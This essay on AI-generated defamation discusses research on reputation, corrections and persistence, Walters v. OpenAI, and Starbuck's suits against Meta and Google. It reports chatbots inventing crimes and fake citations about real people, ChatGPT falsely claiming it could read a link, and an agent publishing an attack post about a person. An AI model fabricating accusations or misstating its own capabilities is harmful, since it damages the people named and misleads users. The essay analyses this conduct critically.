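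The link between online reputation and money is easier to measure for businesses. Michael Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) compared restaurants in Washington State whose average Yelp scores fell just above or just below the point at which Yelp rounds up to the next half star. These restaurants are nearly identical in quality, so a difference in revenue must come from the displayed rating. One extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9%. The effect came from independent restaurants. Ratings made no difference to chains, presumably because customers already knew what to expect there. By analogy, a false post should hurt a little-known teacher more than a celebrity, though Luca did not study people. Unlike Calder, a restaurant also has sales records from before and after the damage.

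No published study appears to have followed people harmed by text from AI agents or chatbots to see what happened to their work and relationships. The available records concern the companies. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of responses to AI incidents, includes the case of a Norwegian man who ChatGPT falsely said had killed two of his sons. The study lists OpenAI's change to its product and the complaint to the data protection authority, but nothing about the man's later life.

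### How long pages stay up and how long they rank

Many web pages disappear within a few years. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of nearly a million pages that the non-profit archive Common Crawl had recorded between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and about a fifth of those from 2021.

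For Calder, the more important number is the 62% of pages from 2013 that were still online ten years later. That average is a poor guide to how long any particular post will last, because the sample covers every kind of page, including those for closed shops and past events. Someone who wants to hurt a person has a reason to keep the page up, while an operator who has lost interest in an agent may let its blog lapse.

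The same researchers followed 4.8 million public tweets from spring 2023 for up to three months. By the end, 18% were no longer visible, usually because the whole account had gone private or disappeared. Half of the tweets that vanished did so within six days. A post that is still up after a few weeks is therefore probably past the period when its author was most likely to take it down. About 6% of the tweets disappeared and later came back, for example when a suspended account returned, so finding a post missing once doesn't prove that it has gone for good.

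In all of these figures, a page counts as gone when its address stops working, even if there are copies elsewhere, such as the one GitHub kept of MJ Rathbun's first post. The researchers could identify the missing pages only because Common Crawl had kept a record of them. AI companies use Common Crawl's archive as training data, so a model can learn a story from a page that no longer exists.

There is much less evidence on how long a damaging page keeps its place in search results. Nobody seems to have tracked this for ordinary people. Acquisti and Fong's experiment gives an indirect answer, because it depended on employers finding the invented profiles. The researchers chose names that nobody else on Facebook or LinkedIn had, and checked every week that the profiles were still among the top results on Google, Bing and Yahoo. They kept them there for the months the experiment ran. But they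 had tested several names to find ones that worked, and large sites like Facebook tend to rank well, while a new blog may not.

A page ranks high for a name when few other pages mention that name, as is the case for many private people. A teacher with an uncommon name and no website may have a single blog post as her whole public record. A post about someone named John Smith is harder to find because thousands of people share his name. A public figure usually has news coverage and official pages that push an obscure attack down the search results.

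AI Overviews complicate the question of rank. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google produces them with a custom Gemini model that works alongside the normal ranking system and draws on web pages. Deleting or delisting the page should therefore usually remove the summary's source, but probably not at once. The summary can also change from one week to the next while the page stays the same. If it accuses Calder on Monday and not on Thursday, the harm may be brief, but she will struggle to prove what the head teacher read unless somebody saved a copy.

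### Whether a correction changes readers' minds

Psychologists call it the "continued influence effect" when a false claim keeps affecting people's judgements after they learn that it is false. In the usual experiment, participants read an account of an invented event, such as a warehouse fire, that gives a cause and later retracts it. Many still mention the retracted cause when they answer questions about the event.

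On average, misinformation has little remaining influence after it is corrected. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence of r = –.05, where 0 is no effect and –1 is the strongest possible. This is barely distinguishable from zero. A correction that readers see seems to remove most of the harm.

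However, corrections had less effect when people had met the falsehood several times, when they attributed it to a credible source, or when time had passed before the correction arrived. These conditions could all apply to Calder. A search engine or chatbot can repeat a claim to the same person many times, and many users consider it reliable. A court case takes months or years, so a correction that follows a judgment arrives long after the claim.

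Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood, which is a reason to want a retraction on the operator's blog as well as a rebuttal from Calder. It isn't clear whether this holds when the source is an agent. MJ Rathbun's apology came from the same account as the attack, but no experiment has tested whether readers treat a program's apology as sincere.

Laboratory studies may also overstate how well corrections work. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), an earlier meta-analysis of 65 studies, found that corrections reduced belief in falsehoods invented for an experiment far more (r = .48) than belief in real ones (r = .14). Participants have no previous attachment to an invented claim and little reason to doubt its correction.

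Most of this research concerns events, and judgements about people may work differently. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative information about politicians continued to lower participants' opinion of them after the participants had accepted a correction. This effect, which Thorson calls a belief echo, occurred even when the correction came immediately. One design used a false report that a candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. There, the echo appeared only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed, which suggests that people hold on to an accusation more readily when they are already inclined to dislike the person.

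*Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether accusations still affect people's opinions after being refuted, using mock social media posts and two groups of roughly 440 and 520 Americans. Participants read about fictional candidates, some of whom were accused of misconduct before the accusation was factually refuted. Immediately afterwards, participants rated the accused candidates about half a standard deviation lower than those who had faced no accusation, a moderate effect. After 20 to 30 minutes, the gap had halved. In the second group, it was about the same size two days later as after half an hour.

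When participants had to choose between two candidates, they also picked the wrongly accused one less often. A head teacher with a shortlist makes a similar choice, and a faint unease can decide between two similar applicants. Forgetting the refutation doesn't seem to explain the effect, because participants who remembered both the accusation and the refutation still gave lower ratings.

Other experiments have found no such effect. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave participants 27 short statements, nearly all dull, about a fictitious man called John. One said he had done something bad, such as having an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later statement retracted it. The retracted claim still lowered participants' opinion of John in one of three experiments, but in the other two they discounted it completely. The paper also describes an earlier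 experiment in which people fully forgave a student after learning that he had not slapped his girlfriend.

One explanation for the difference is that a retraction works when the claim is isolated and works badly when it fits something people already believe. There is no common belief that students slap their girlfriends, but there is one that politicians take dirty money. Calder's case is somewhere in between, because few people think that teachers steal, but the post also explains why she left her last school. Psychologists have found that when an explanation is removed and not replaced, people fall back on the old story, and that supplying the true explanation works better. Saying that Calder left for a job nearer home should therefore help her more than saying that she did not steal.

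The longest delay in Cohen and colleagues' experiments was two days, and no one has measured whether an impression like the one of Calder lasts for years or fades within months. All of the participants also saw the correction, whereas a head teacher who rejected Calder last spring probably never will.

### When a language model repeats the story

A person who reads a correction can remember it, but a language model answers many people, and each answer depends on both its training and the pages it reads before replying. Researchers began testing this directly in 2025 and 2026, using general facts rather than accusations against real people.

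In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated a small online community in which four commercial models wrote short articles from a mix of true and false accounts. In one version, the source material for each round included articles from the previous round, and in the other, outside material replaced those articles. After five rounds, articles in the first version contained the complete false claim 7.29 percentage points more often than those in the second, but endorsed it 8.33 points less often. The 12 test facts were things like the location of a NASA briefing.

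For Calder, this would mean that a chatbot stops stating that she stole and starts saying that some reports accuse her of it. An employer would still read about a theft, even though the developer's lawyer would call the change an improvement. Correcting the copies also does little while the original stays online. When Liu removed the false detail from the recycled articles, the repetition mostly continued because the original false accounts were still among the inputs and outnumbered the true ones by three to one.

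A false claim is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it, because it can survive after every page containing it is gone. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on texts with false facts, such as a wrong capital city, and then used the models' answers to play a guessing game about capitals. Retraining on true statements corrected the answers to direct questions, but not the decisions in the game that depended on the same facts. Similarly, a developer could correct a model's answer to "Did Ruth Calder steal from her school?", and the false claim could still affect how the model ranks Calder when an employer gives it ten applicants. Nobody has tested this with a real person's name.

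The researchers found something similar with real posts. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Of 36 answers from models trained on the misleading posts, 15 included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. When the researchers kept the misleading wording but used the correct figure of 24, the models still produced the arrest story. Correcting the number, or any other checkable detail, may therefore leave the accusation in place.

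The models were mostly small, and the capital city experiments used 1,000 false statements for each fact. An ordinary enemy would not write a thousand pages about a teacher, though an agent could easily do it. One blog post would probably have little effect on what a model learns in training, but it would matter far more if the model found it when somebody asked about Calder.

Sometimes no web page contains the false claim. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that the way developers train language models would produce errors even if the training data contained none. A model can therefore invent a crime for someone about whom nobody has written anything bad. Deleting or delisting pages does not help in that case, and only the developer can change the model's answer.

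Telling a chatbot that it is wrong does not reliably stop it from repeating a false claim. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models sometimes retracted wrong answers but usually did not, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. The study excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step and reconsider more often, so newer systems may do better. But in a complaint that Dickinson cites, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Meta's model kept publishing a false accusation after he had denied it. Even if a model apologises to Calder, the correction normally applies only to her conversation, so the next person who asks about her may still see the false claim.

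## The first US judgment: Walters v. OpenAI

On 19 May 2025, a US court ruled for the first time on whether a chatbot's developer must pay when the chatbot makes a false statement about someone. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, against the radio host Mark Walters. She gave several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Some would protect a developer against almost any plaintiff, but others applied because the false statement had reached only one, rather unusual reader.

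### What Riehl saw

Walters hosts two national radio programmes about gun rights. On 3 May 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation, sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of it. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand and sat on the Foundation's board, wanted a summary of the Foundation's complaint. He had been friends with Walters for more than ten years.

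OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts the chat. Riehl first pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and pasted in only a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. When he sent the link again, it produced a summary of a different lawsuit, about a treasurer of the Foundation who had embezzled its money. Riehl asked whether it could read the link, and ChatGPT said it could and named Mark Walters as the treasurer.

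Walters had never been the treasurer, and nobody had sued him. The version Riehl used, GPT-3.5 Turbo, really could not open links. Its answer was probably based on little more than his question about "accusations" and a web address containing the Foundation's initials and the word "Complaint". The model then produced the full text of an imaginary complaint, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, named after the Foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb.

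Riehl had received several warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. OpenAI's terms of use, which he had accepted twice, the second time that same day, advised users to check the output. A line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He also used ChatGPT to draft articles and had seen it give "flat-out fictional" answers before.

Riehl checked the story fairly thoroughly. He searched online for accusations against Walters and found none, and the case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021. His business partner thought the story could be true and suggested asking Gottlieb, who told Riehl that it was completely made up. These checks took about 90 minutes, and Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters both entered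 the same prompts, but ChatGPT did not repeat the story. Walters sued a month later.

The two sides disagreed about whether Riehl had ever believed the story. OpenAI pointed out that he had seen at once that the summary was wrong and knew Walters had never handled the Foundation's money. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quotes Riehl's testimony that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point" and that he wasn't sure the story was false until he had spoken to Gottlieb. Both accounts can be true, because Riehl knew this was not the Ferguson complaint but suspected for a while that ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit in files that were not public. OpenAI acknowledged that testimony in a footnote.

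### Would a reasonable reader take it as fact?

*Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), by Loeb & Loeb, explains that under Georgia law a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Judge Cason held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have understood ChatGPT's answer that way. Riehl had seen the warnings, he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and it had told him that it could not open the link. Such a user, she wrote, would not have believed the answer "without attempting to verify it". The longest extracts from her order are in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on the blog of Eric Goldman, a law professor who thinks the lawsuit was terrible.

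The phrase about verifying is the weakest part of the order, because somebody who checks an accusation has usually understood it. A head teacher who reads that Calder stole from a trip fund and rings her old school has taken the accusation as a factual claim, not a joke, and wants to know whether it is true.

The warnings were also very general, so readers could not learn from them which answers were wrong. Walters's lawyer compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". Georgia courts had already held that labelling a book "fiction" or a "novel" does not protect it if readers could reasonably take part of it as fact. OpenAI cited cases in which cautious wording defeated a claim. The ones Walters discussed were mostly about opinions or predictions, such as a remark that a bad audit "should prove" fraud, whereas ChatGPT's answer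 about him contained no such hedge.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, which supported neither side, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) of New York University's law school similarly argue that warnings are only one part of the context. OpenAI also advertised its models as accurate, and in this chat ChatGPT contradicted its own disclaimer by answering that it could read the document. They cite Volokh's example of a newspaper that accuses a man of child abuse. Nobody thinks a front-page notice that the newspaper sometimes gets things wrong would protect it.

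The best defence of the ruling is that Riehl had much more than a general warning. Unlike most readers, he had the real complaint in front of him and knew the man it supposedly accused. Even so, it is doubtful that the judge should have decided the point without a jury. On a motion for summary judgment, a court must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, and Walters's brief lists more than forty passages in which Riehl testified that the story seemed plausible.

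This ground depended heavily on the reader. The head teacher who asks a chatbot about Calder has never met her and has no document to compare with the answer. Today's chatbots can also search the web, so the answer may come with a link to the blog post. The standing warning is the only thing Judge Cason relied on that would necessarily remain, though the head teacher might also be generally aware that chatbots make mistakes.

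Goldman observes that if the warning alone were enough, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless, since every developer would print one. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects warnings to count for less as people come to trust AI more and stop checking. OpenAI noted this problem in 2023, writing in a document about GPT-4, quoted by Musser and colleagues, that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". Courts elsewhere have already been less receptive to warnings. A Delaware court distinguished *Walters* in a case against Google, and a Munich court issued an order against Google in May 2026 despite its warnings.

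### Whether OpenAI was careless

Judge Cason decided that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. But she also held that he would have lost under the negligence standard for private people, and this holding matters most to someone like Calder.

In a Georgia defamation case, negligence means using less skill and care than a reasonable publisher would in the defendant's position. Plaintiffs usually need an expert to establish that standard. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, reported that all the major language models hallucinate, that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce the problem, and that nobody can check the accuracy of each answer while the model is writing it. Walters offered no expert in reply, and his brief asserted that OpenAI had not denied negligence, although a section of OpenAI's brief did deny it. The judge therefore had only White's account,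 and she accepted that OpenAI "leads the AI industry in attempting to reduce and avoid mistaken output" (order quoted by the law firm Benesch).

Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. Judge Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer, however careful, "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without paying for every mistake.

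She seems right about that. Every newspaper knows it will print some false statements next year, but that does not make it negligent each time. An error rate does not show whether reasonable care would have caught a particular error. A rule that made developers pay for all errors would also come close to the liability without fault that *Gertz* rules out.

But under product liability law, a plaintiff can argue that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost and would have prevented the harm, without arguing that the product should never have existed. Musser and colleagues proposed borrowing this test, and would use agency law to judge how well a company supervises its product after release. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) treats the safer-design test as the centre of their argument.

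The test fits Riehl's chat quite well. The defect was that ChatGPT, which could not open links, summarised one anyway after correctly refusing the first time. A plaintiff's expert could have testified about whether OpenAI could have made it refuse every time in the spring of 2023, what that would have cost, and how many useful answers would have been lost. If no workable fix existed, OpenAI should win. The test would therefore set a real standard of care without making developers liable for everything their models get wrong.

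A developer could also require a source for a small class of risky statements, such as accusations of crime against named people, which weakens White's point that nobody can check every answer. By December 2024, ChatGPT was breaking off its responses when certain people's names came up, according to a news report that Musser and colleagues cite. This precaution is crude, since it also blocks true information and affects anyone who shares the name, but it shows that a developer can take precautions for particular people without reading every conversation.

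Another difficulty, raised on Eric Goldman's blog, is that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the standard by which courts will judge it. Under ordinary negligence law, however, a company can be liable even if it follows industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Georgia gives a profession more say over its own standard in defamation cases, so this argument would be harder for a plaintiff to make there.

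The design theory is now before the courts in another form, in a suit against OpenAI that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) covered in April. The plaintiff alleges that a ChatGPT user was generating clinical-sounding reports defaming her and sending them to her family and colleagues. She says she gave OpenAI the user's name and asked it to step in, but it chose not to. She is suing for negligence and a design defect. These are only allegations, and even on her account a person chose to send the reports.

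The negligence ruling, unlike the ruling about the reader, did not depend on Riehl. Walters would have lost on it even if many people had believed the story, because he had not collected the evidence to prove negligence. A private plaintiff with a good expert could do better before the same judge.

### Actual malice

Walters disputed that he was a public figure at all. He accepted that he was well known among gun rights supporters, but said that ChatGPT had made up the public controversy about embezzlement at the Foundation. His lawyer gave the example of Enron, where the controversy was about fraud, not energy, even though the company traded energy.

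OpenAI defined the controversy more broadly, as the advocacy of gun rights organisations. On that definition, an accusation that Walters stole from one of them is relevant because it affects whether people should trust him on the subject. Judge Cason agreed that he was a public figure for this purpose and noted that his programme reached 1.2 million people each quarter-hour.

This is a reasonable result for a man with that kind of audience, but the broad definition could be harsh on less prominent people. OpenAI's brief cites Georgia cases in which a single interview helped turn someone into a public figure on a topic. If Calder had once spoken to a local paper about school funding, a defendant could argue that a claim about the trip fund was relevant to that debate, and that she too had to prove actual malice.

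Walters argued that OpenAI's own warnings were evidence of malice, since the company knew that ChatGPT made things up and constantly told users so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Judge Cason did not think that was enough. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) reports that she required evidence that somebody at OpenAI had a way of knowing that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. Knowing that ChatGPT might make a mistake was different from being aware that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false.

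This follows from the older cases. Actual malice concerns a particular statement, and a publisher that corrects its errors and warns readers does not appear indifferent to the truth. If general awareness of mistakes were enough to prove actual malice, the developers most open about their mistakes would be the easiest to sue.

The argument gets weaker when the error rate is very high. William Walters (not the plaintiff) and Esther Wilder found fabricated references in 55% of GPT-3.5's outputs, according to the brief by Musser and colleagues. If a company knows that more than half of its model's answers of some kind are false, it knows that any one of them is probably false. This reasoning applies even more strongly to Riehl's request, because a model that cannot open a link, and whose training data ended in 2021, can get the contents of a 2023 lawsuit right only by luck. An employee who knew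 that ChatGPT responded to links in this way would have known that the summaries were probably false without seeing any of them.

Judge Cason's wording leaves some room for this argument, since she asked about *any* way of knowing. But Walters offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the pattern, and *Sullivan* would still require that knowledge to be in the minds of the people responsible. His lawyer objected that this requirement dates from a time when people handled everything in a newspaper, and that OpenAI was asking for immunity because it had built a machine that publishes without human involvement. That is a fair complaint about the rule, but a county judge could not have changed it.

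This ground does not depend on the reader either, and it is the biggest threat to public figures' claims. A famous person could lose contracts because thousands of people believed a false answer, and still have no claim unless someone at the company knew enough about that answer or that type of answer.

### Damages

At his deposition, Walters admitted that he was not claiming to have been harmed. Nobody had told him they believed the story. In texts to friends, he celebrated the "massive publicity" from the lawsuit. That left him with claims for presumed damages and for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

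Judge Cason rejected presumed damages because Walters had said he was unharmed. She also considered the subject a matter of public concern, so he would have needed to prove actual malice. Walters had tried to avoid that rule by citing *Dun & Bradstreet* to argue that the matter was private. The false statement in that case went to five subscribers, and ChatGPT's answer went to one person.

He also failed to get punitive damages because he had not asked for a correction or retraction before suing, as Georgia requires. His lawyer argued that a request would have been futile because Riehl already knew the truth, OpenAI denied having made any statement, and it was unclear how anyone could retract an answer from a finished chat. The last point is a good one, since a newspaper can print a correction for the same readers, whereas a developer would have to find the person who saw the answer. Still,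 anyone in Walters's position should send a request, because it takes almost no effort and at least tells the company about the error.

This ground depended more on the particular facts than the others did. A claimant who can show a cancelled contract and an email explaining why would be in a much stronger position. English law would probably have produced the same result. Tedone expects a claimant to struggle to show serious harm when the only reader did not believe the statement.

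### How far the judgment reaches

*Walters* is a trial court decision and does not bind other courts. *Defamation in the AI Era*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes it as reassuring for developers but narrow. Walters apparently did not appeal the judgment. His earlier appeal, in November 2023, was only about legal costs. OpenAI had moved the case to federal court and later conceded that it could not justify doing so, but the federal judge would not make it pay Walters's lawyers, as Law360's *Man Allegedly Defamed By ChatGPT Appeals Attorney Fee Ruling* (2023) reported. OpenAI's main brief did not invoke Section 230, so the judgment gives no guidance on it.

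AEI welcomes the result because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what a chatbot tells them. That division of labour is sensible when a journalist is involved, as in this case, where Riehl checked the false claim and it spread no further.

An agent that posts to the open web removes that step. No court appears to have applied *Walters* to such a case, so the rest of this paragraph extends the ruling by argument. A head teacher who finds the blog post about Calder through a search engine has not written a prompt, seen the program refuse to open a link, or read a warning under a text box. The head teacher never accepted any terms of use and may not know that a program wrote the post. Almost none of the facts that supported the ruling about the reasonable reader would then be present. A label like the one on MJ Rathbun's site would help the defendant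 a little, but a reader can know that a machine wrote an accusation and still take it as an accusation.

The developer's warnings would still have reached the operator, and they would count against him. OpenAI's terms in 2023 advised users to evaluate the output, including through human review. An operator who accepted terms like these and then let an agent publish accusations nobody had read would have trouble claiming he took reasonable care. The developer could say it had told him to check, but that sounds less convincing when the product's main attraction is that it works without supervision.

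White's argument about speed also mostly doesn't apply to an agent that publishes blog posts. OpenAI could say that checking answers would ruin a product that responds in seconds, but nobody is waiting for a blog post about a local school. The agent could save a draft and ask for approval, or hold back any post that accuses a named person of a crime, and the delay would do the operator very little harm. A plaintiff could propose this as the safer design and would have a far better chance than Walters had.

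The damage would also be easier to prove, though still not easy. The post has fixed wording and a web address, so Calder can save a copy, count the visits if the host keeps records, and ask the operator for a retraction on the same page. ChatGPT's answer to Riehl appeared in a private chat, and neither he nor Walters could reproduce it.

OpenAI also argued, in a footnote, that faulty software output is not a publication. It relied on *Murray v. ILG Technologies* (2019), a federal case over bar exam software. Judge Cason did not rest her decision on this point. If another court accepted the argument, it could be a serious obstacle to a claim against an agent's developer, but it would be hard to apply to an operator who set up a public blog for people to read.

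The ruling on actual malice would apply almost unchanged to autonomous agents. If an agent had posted the embezzlement story on a blog, Walters would still have had to show that someone at the developer or the operator knew it was probably false. The simplest way to get that evidence would have been to tell them the story was false, which he did not do until he sued.

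## Public figures who gave notice: Starbuck and Keene against Google

Robby Starbuck and James Keene say that, unlike Walters, they each warned Google several times before suing, and that its products kept making false statements about them. Both must prove actual malice. In 2026, judges in Delaware and Illinois let their cases continue without deciding whether the allegations are true. No court appears to have gone further in either case by early December 2026.

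### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Starbuck is a filmmaker and activist from Tennessee who campaigns against diversity programmes at large companies. In August 2024 he was campaigning against the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson when an unhappy dealership posted a screenshot from Meta's chatbot to attack him, as Fortune reported. He found that the chatbot was falsely placing him in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says he was at home in Tennessee that day.

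Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware in 2025, and the company settled that August. Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta took Starbuck on as an adviser on bias in its AI. If Meta also paid him, the amount is not public. No judge decided whether Meta had defamed him, so the settlement sets no precedent. Few other people could get this remedy, because a company that conservatives accuse of bias would have no use for someone like the schoolteacher Ruth Calder as an adviser.

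### The warnings to Google and the 22 statements

According to the complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Russell, Baughman and colleagues, 2025), Starbuck's dispute with Google began in December 2023 with Bard, the company's early chatbot. Bard had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and cited articles and books that do not exist. It had also written arguments for executing him. On 13 December he posted about this on X, tagged Google's chief executive and one of its chief scientists, and asked for a retraction. A Google employee contacted him the same day and asked him to email her the details.

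Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini model on 8 February 2024. Two weeks later Starbuck posted again, tagging a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then began following his account. On 24 February the employee wrote that she had tried to help him but failed, and that she had resigned the day before.

The record contains little about the next year and a half. Then Starbuck's lawyers sent Google formal letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal support team confirmed receiving them. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October. Seventeen of them date from the first two weeks of that period.

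Nine of the statements concerned sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor and the mistreatment of performers in the adult film industry, where he says he has never worked. Four placed him at the Capitol riot. Six accused him of stalking, assault or other crimes, including shooting a man in the leg. The remaining three involved cruelty to an ex-wife who does not exist, a false claim of military service, and a nanny who had supposedly accused him of abuse. Many of the answers cited invented articles, sometimes under the names of real journalists. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements are true.

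ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a Google spokesperson, who said that most of the allegations related to Bard's hallucinations, which Google had dealt with in 2023, and that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading". The first claim does not fit the list, since every statement on it dates from 2025. The second is a more serious defence. Most of the August statements came from Gemma, a model that Google makes mainly for software developers, and Google blames Starbuck's misuse of developer tools.

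### How little Starbuck had to show in Delaware

On 24 July 2026, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Federal courts require the claim to be plausible. Delaware's state courts require only that success be "reasonably conceivable", which Adams treats as a test of possibility, not probability. Google argued for a stricter test in defamation cases because lawsuits can deter people from speaking, but Adams found no Delaware authority for one.

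Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that point. She took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is viable in the "murky waters" of this area of law. Claims Journal (2026) said she had punted on the novel issues. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026), a discussion recorded six days after the ruling, covered Delaware's "unusually permissive" pleading rules. The ruling should therefore encourage plaintiffs who want to see a developer's internal records, but it is a poor guide to who would win at trial.

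Google raised three arguments: that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. Section 230 was not among them.

### Who read the statements

On publication, Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received any of the 22 statements. He had alleged that his children and colleagues were among the recipients. He also described two people who approached him in 2025. One was a woman whose mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes when a member pulled up a "biography" generated by Google AI that contained assault allegations. She asked him whether they were true. The other was a stranger who believed, from something he had read on Google AI, that Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot. Starbuck also cited Gemini output stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

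Google argued that the chatbot's figure was worthless because Starbuck's own case was that its chatbots made things up about him. Adams replied that rejecting the figure would require her to infer that the chatbot never told the truth, and at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. It was possible that the system tracked its users, had counted correctly, and had not been manipulated into giving the number. If so, she could infer that some of the 22 statements had reached some of those people.

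That follows from Delaware's rule, but the number is very weak evidence. A language model has no record of what it told other people unless its developer connects it to one, and Starbuck's lawyers do not allege that Google did. Models produce exact figures as easily as round ones, so the number's precision is not evidence that it is accurate. The figure also seems to date from 9 September 2025, before the last four statements existed. Google's logs would be far better evidence of how many people asked about Starbuck and what they saw, and the ruling lets his lawyers ask for them.

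The accounts of the two people who approached Starbuck are better evidence, though his lawyer conceded at the hearing that both would eventually have to be named and questioned. Their accounts may also concern answers from before August 2025, which would make them less useful on the issue of notice.

Google relied on *Walters* too. Adams pointed out that the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. She also noted that OpenAI had benefited in Georgia because Riehl did not believe the story, whereas a plaintiff in Delaware needs to show only that a reader would understand the statement to be defamatory, not that the reader believed it.

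### Who at Google knew

Both sides accepted, for purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. Under *Sullivan*, that state of mind must be "brought home" to the people at Google responsible for the publication.

Starbuck's best evidence is the two letters, although Adams had not seen them because neither side had attached them. She said he might be able to prove that the letters identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who police the output of Google's AI, and that those people did nothing while the statements kept going out to users.

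The first step of that scenario is doubtful, because both letters are older than all 22 statements. They could well have covered accusations that Google's models were already making, likely including the one about the Capitol riot, but they are very unlikely to have covered a shooting that appears in the complaint for the first time in October. How much this matters depends on how specific a warning has to be. In *Walters*, Judge Cason asked whether anyone was aware that the particular output was probably false. Under that test, Starbuck might succeed over the riot and fail over the shooting.

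Google's next objection was that its legal department does not run its AI. Adams answered that courts have barely considered how the "brought home" rule applies to AI, that managing such a product is a team effort, and that the lawyers might be among the people responsible. This could become the most important question in the case. At a newspaper, a lawyer who gets a complaint can talk to the editor. At a company of Google's size, the person who reads the complaint may be unable to change the model, and the engineer who could change it may never hear of the complaint. If the plaintiff has to find one employee who had both knowledge and control, poor internal communication would help protect a large developer from liability. But treating everything any employee knew as the company's knowledge would abandon *Sullivan*. A reasonable middle course would be to ask what the person responsible for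 acting on such complaints knew and did.

Two other parts of the malice case are weaker. The X posts concerned an older chatbot and different falsehoods, though Adams noted that the two chatbots might have shared a defective design because Bard merged with Gemini. She also cited earlier decisions that treated fabricating a story as evidence of malice. Those decisions fit a reporter who makes up a source and so knows it is fake, but a model's fake citation doesn't show that any person knew it was fake.

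### Warnings, damages and the injunction

Google argued that, because of its disclaimers, no reader could have been deceived and it could not have acted with actual malice. Adams declined to consider the disclaimers because they were not in the complaint and she could not tell which of them, if any, had appeared to the people who read about Starbuck. Google can raise them again once there is evidence.

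On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should apply. Tennessee does not presume damage, even for accusations of serious crime. But its courts accept emotional distress as an injury, and Starbuck had described his fear that somebody who believed the accusations would attack him or his family. Police had already arrested someone for threatening to kill him, and the FBI was investigating other threats. Adams held that this was enough under either state's law, so she did not have to choose between them.

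Starbuck estimates his losses at more than $15 million and also wants an injunction to stop Google's AI from repeating any statement that the court finds defamatory. The Superior Court cannot ordinarily grant a permanent injunction, so his lawyers plan to ask for a transfer to Delaware's Court of Chancery after a trial, or for the same judge to sit with that court's powers. Even then, the order would cover only the statements found defamatory, so it would not be violated if the model made up a different accusation.

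### What a chatbot's confession is worth

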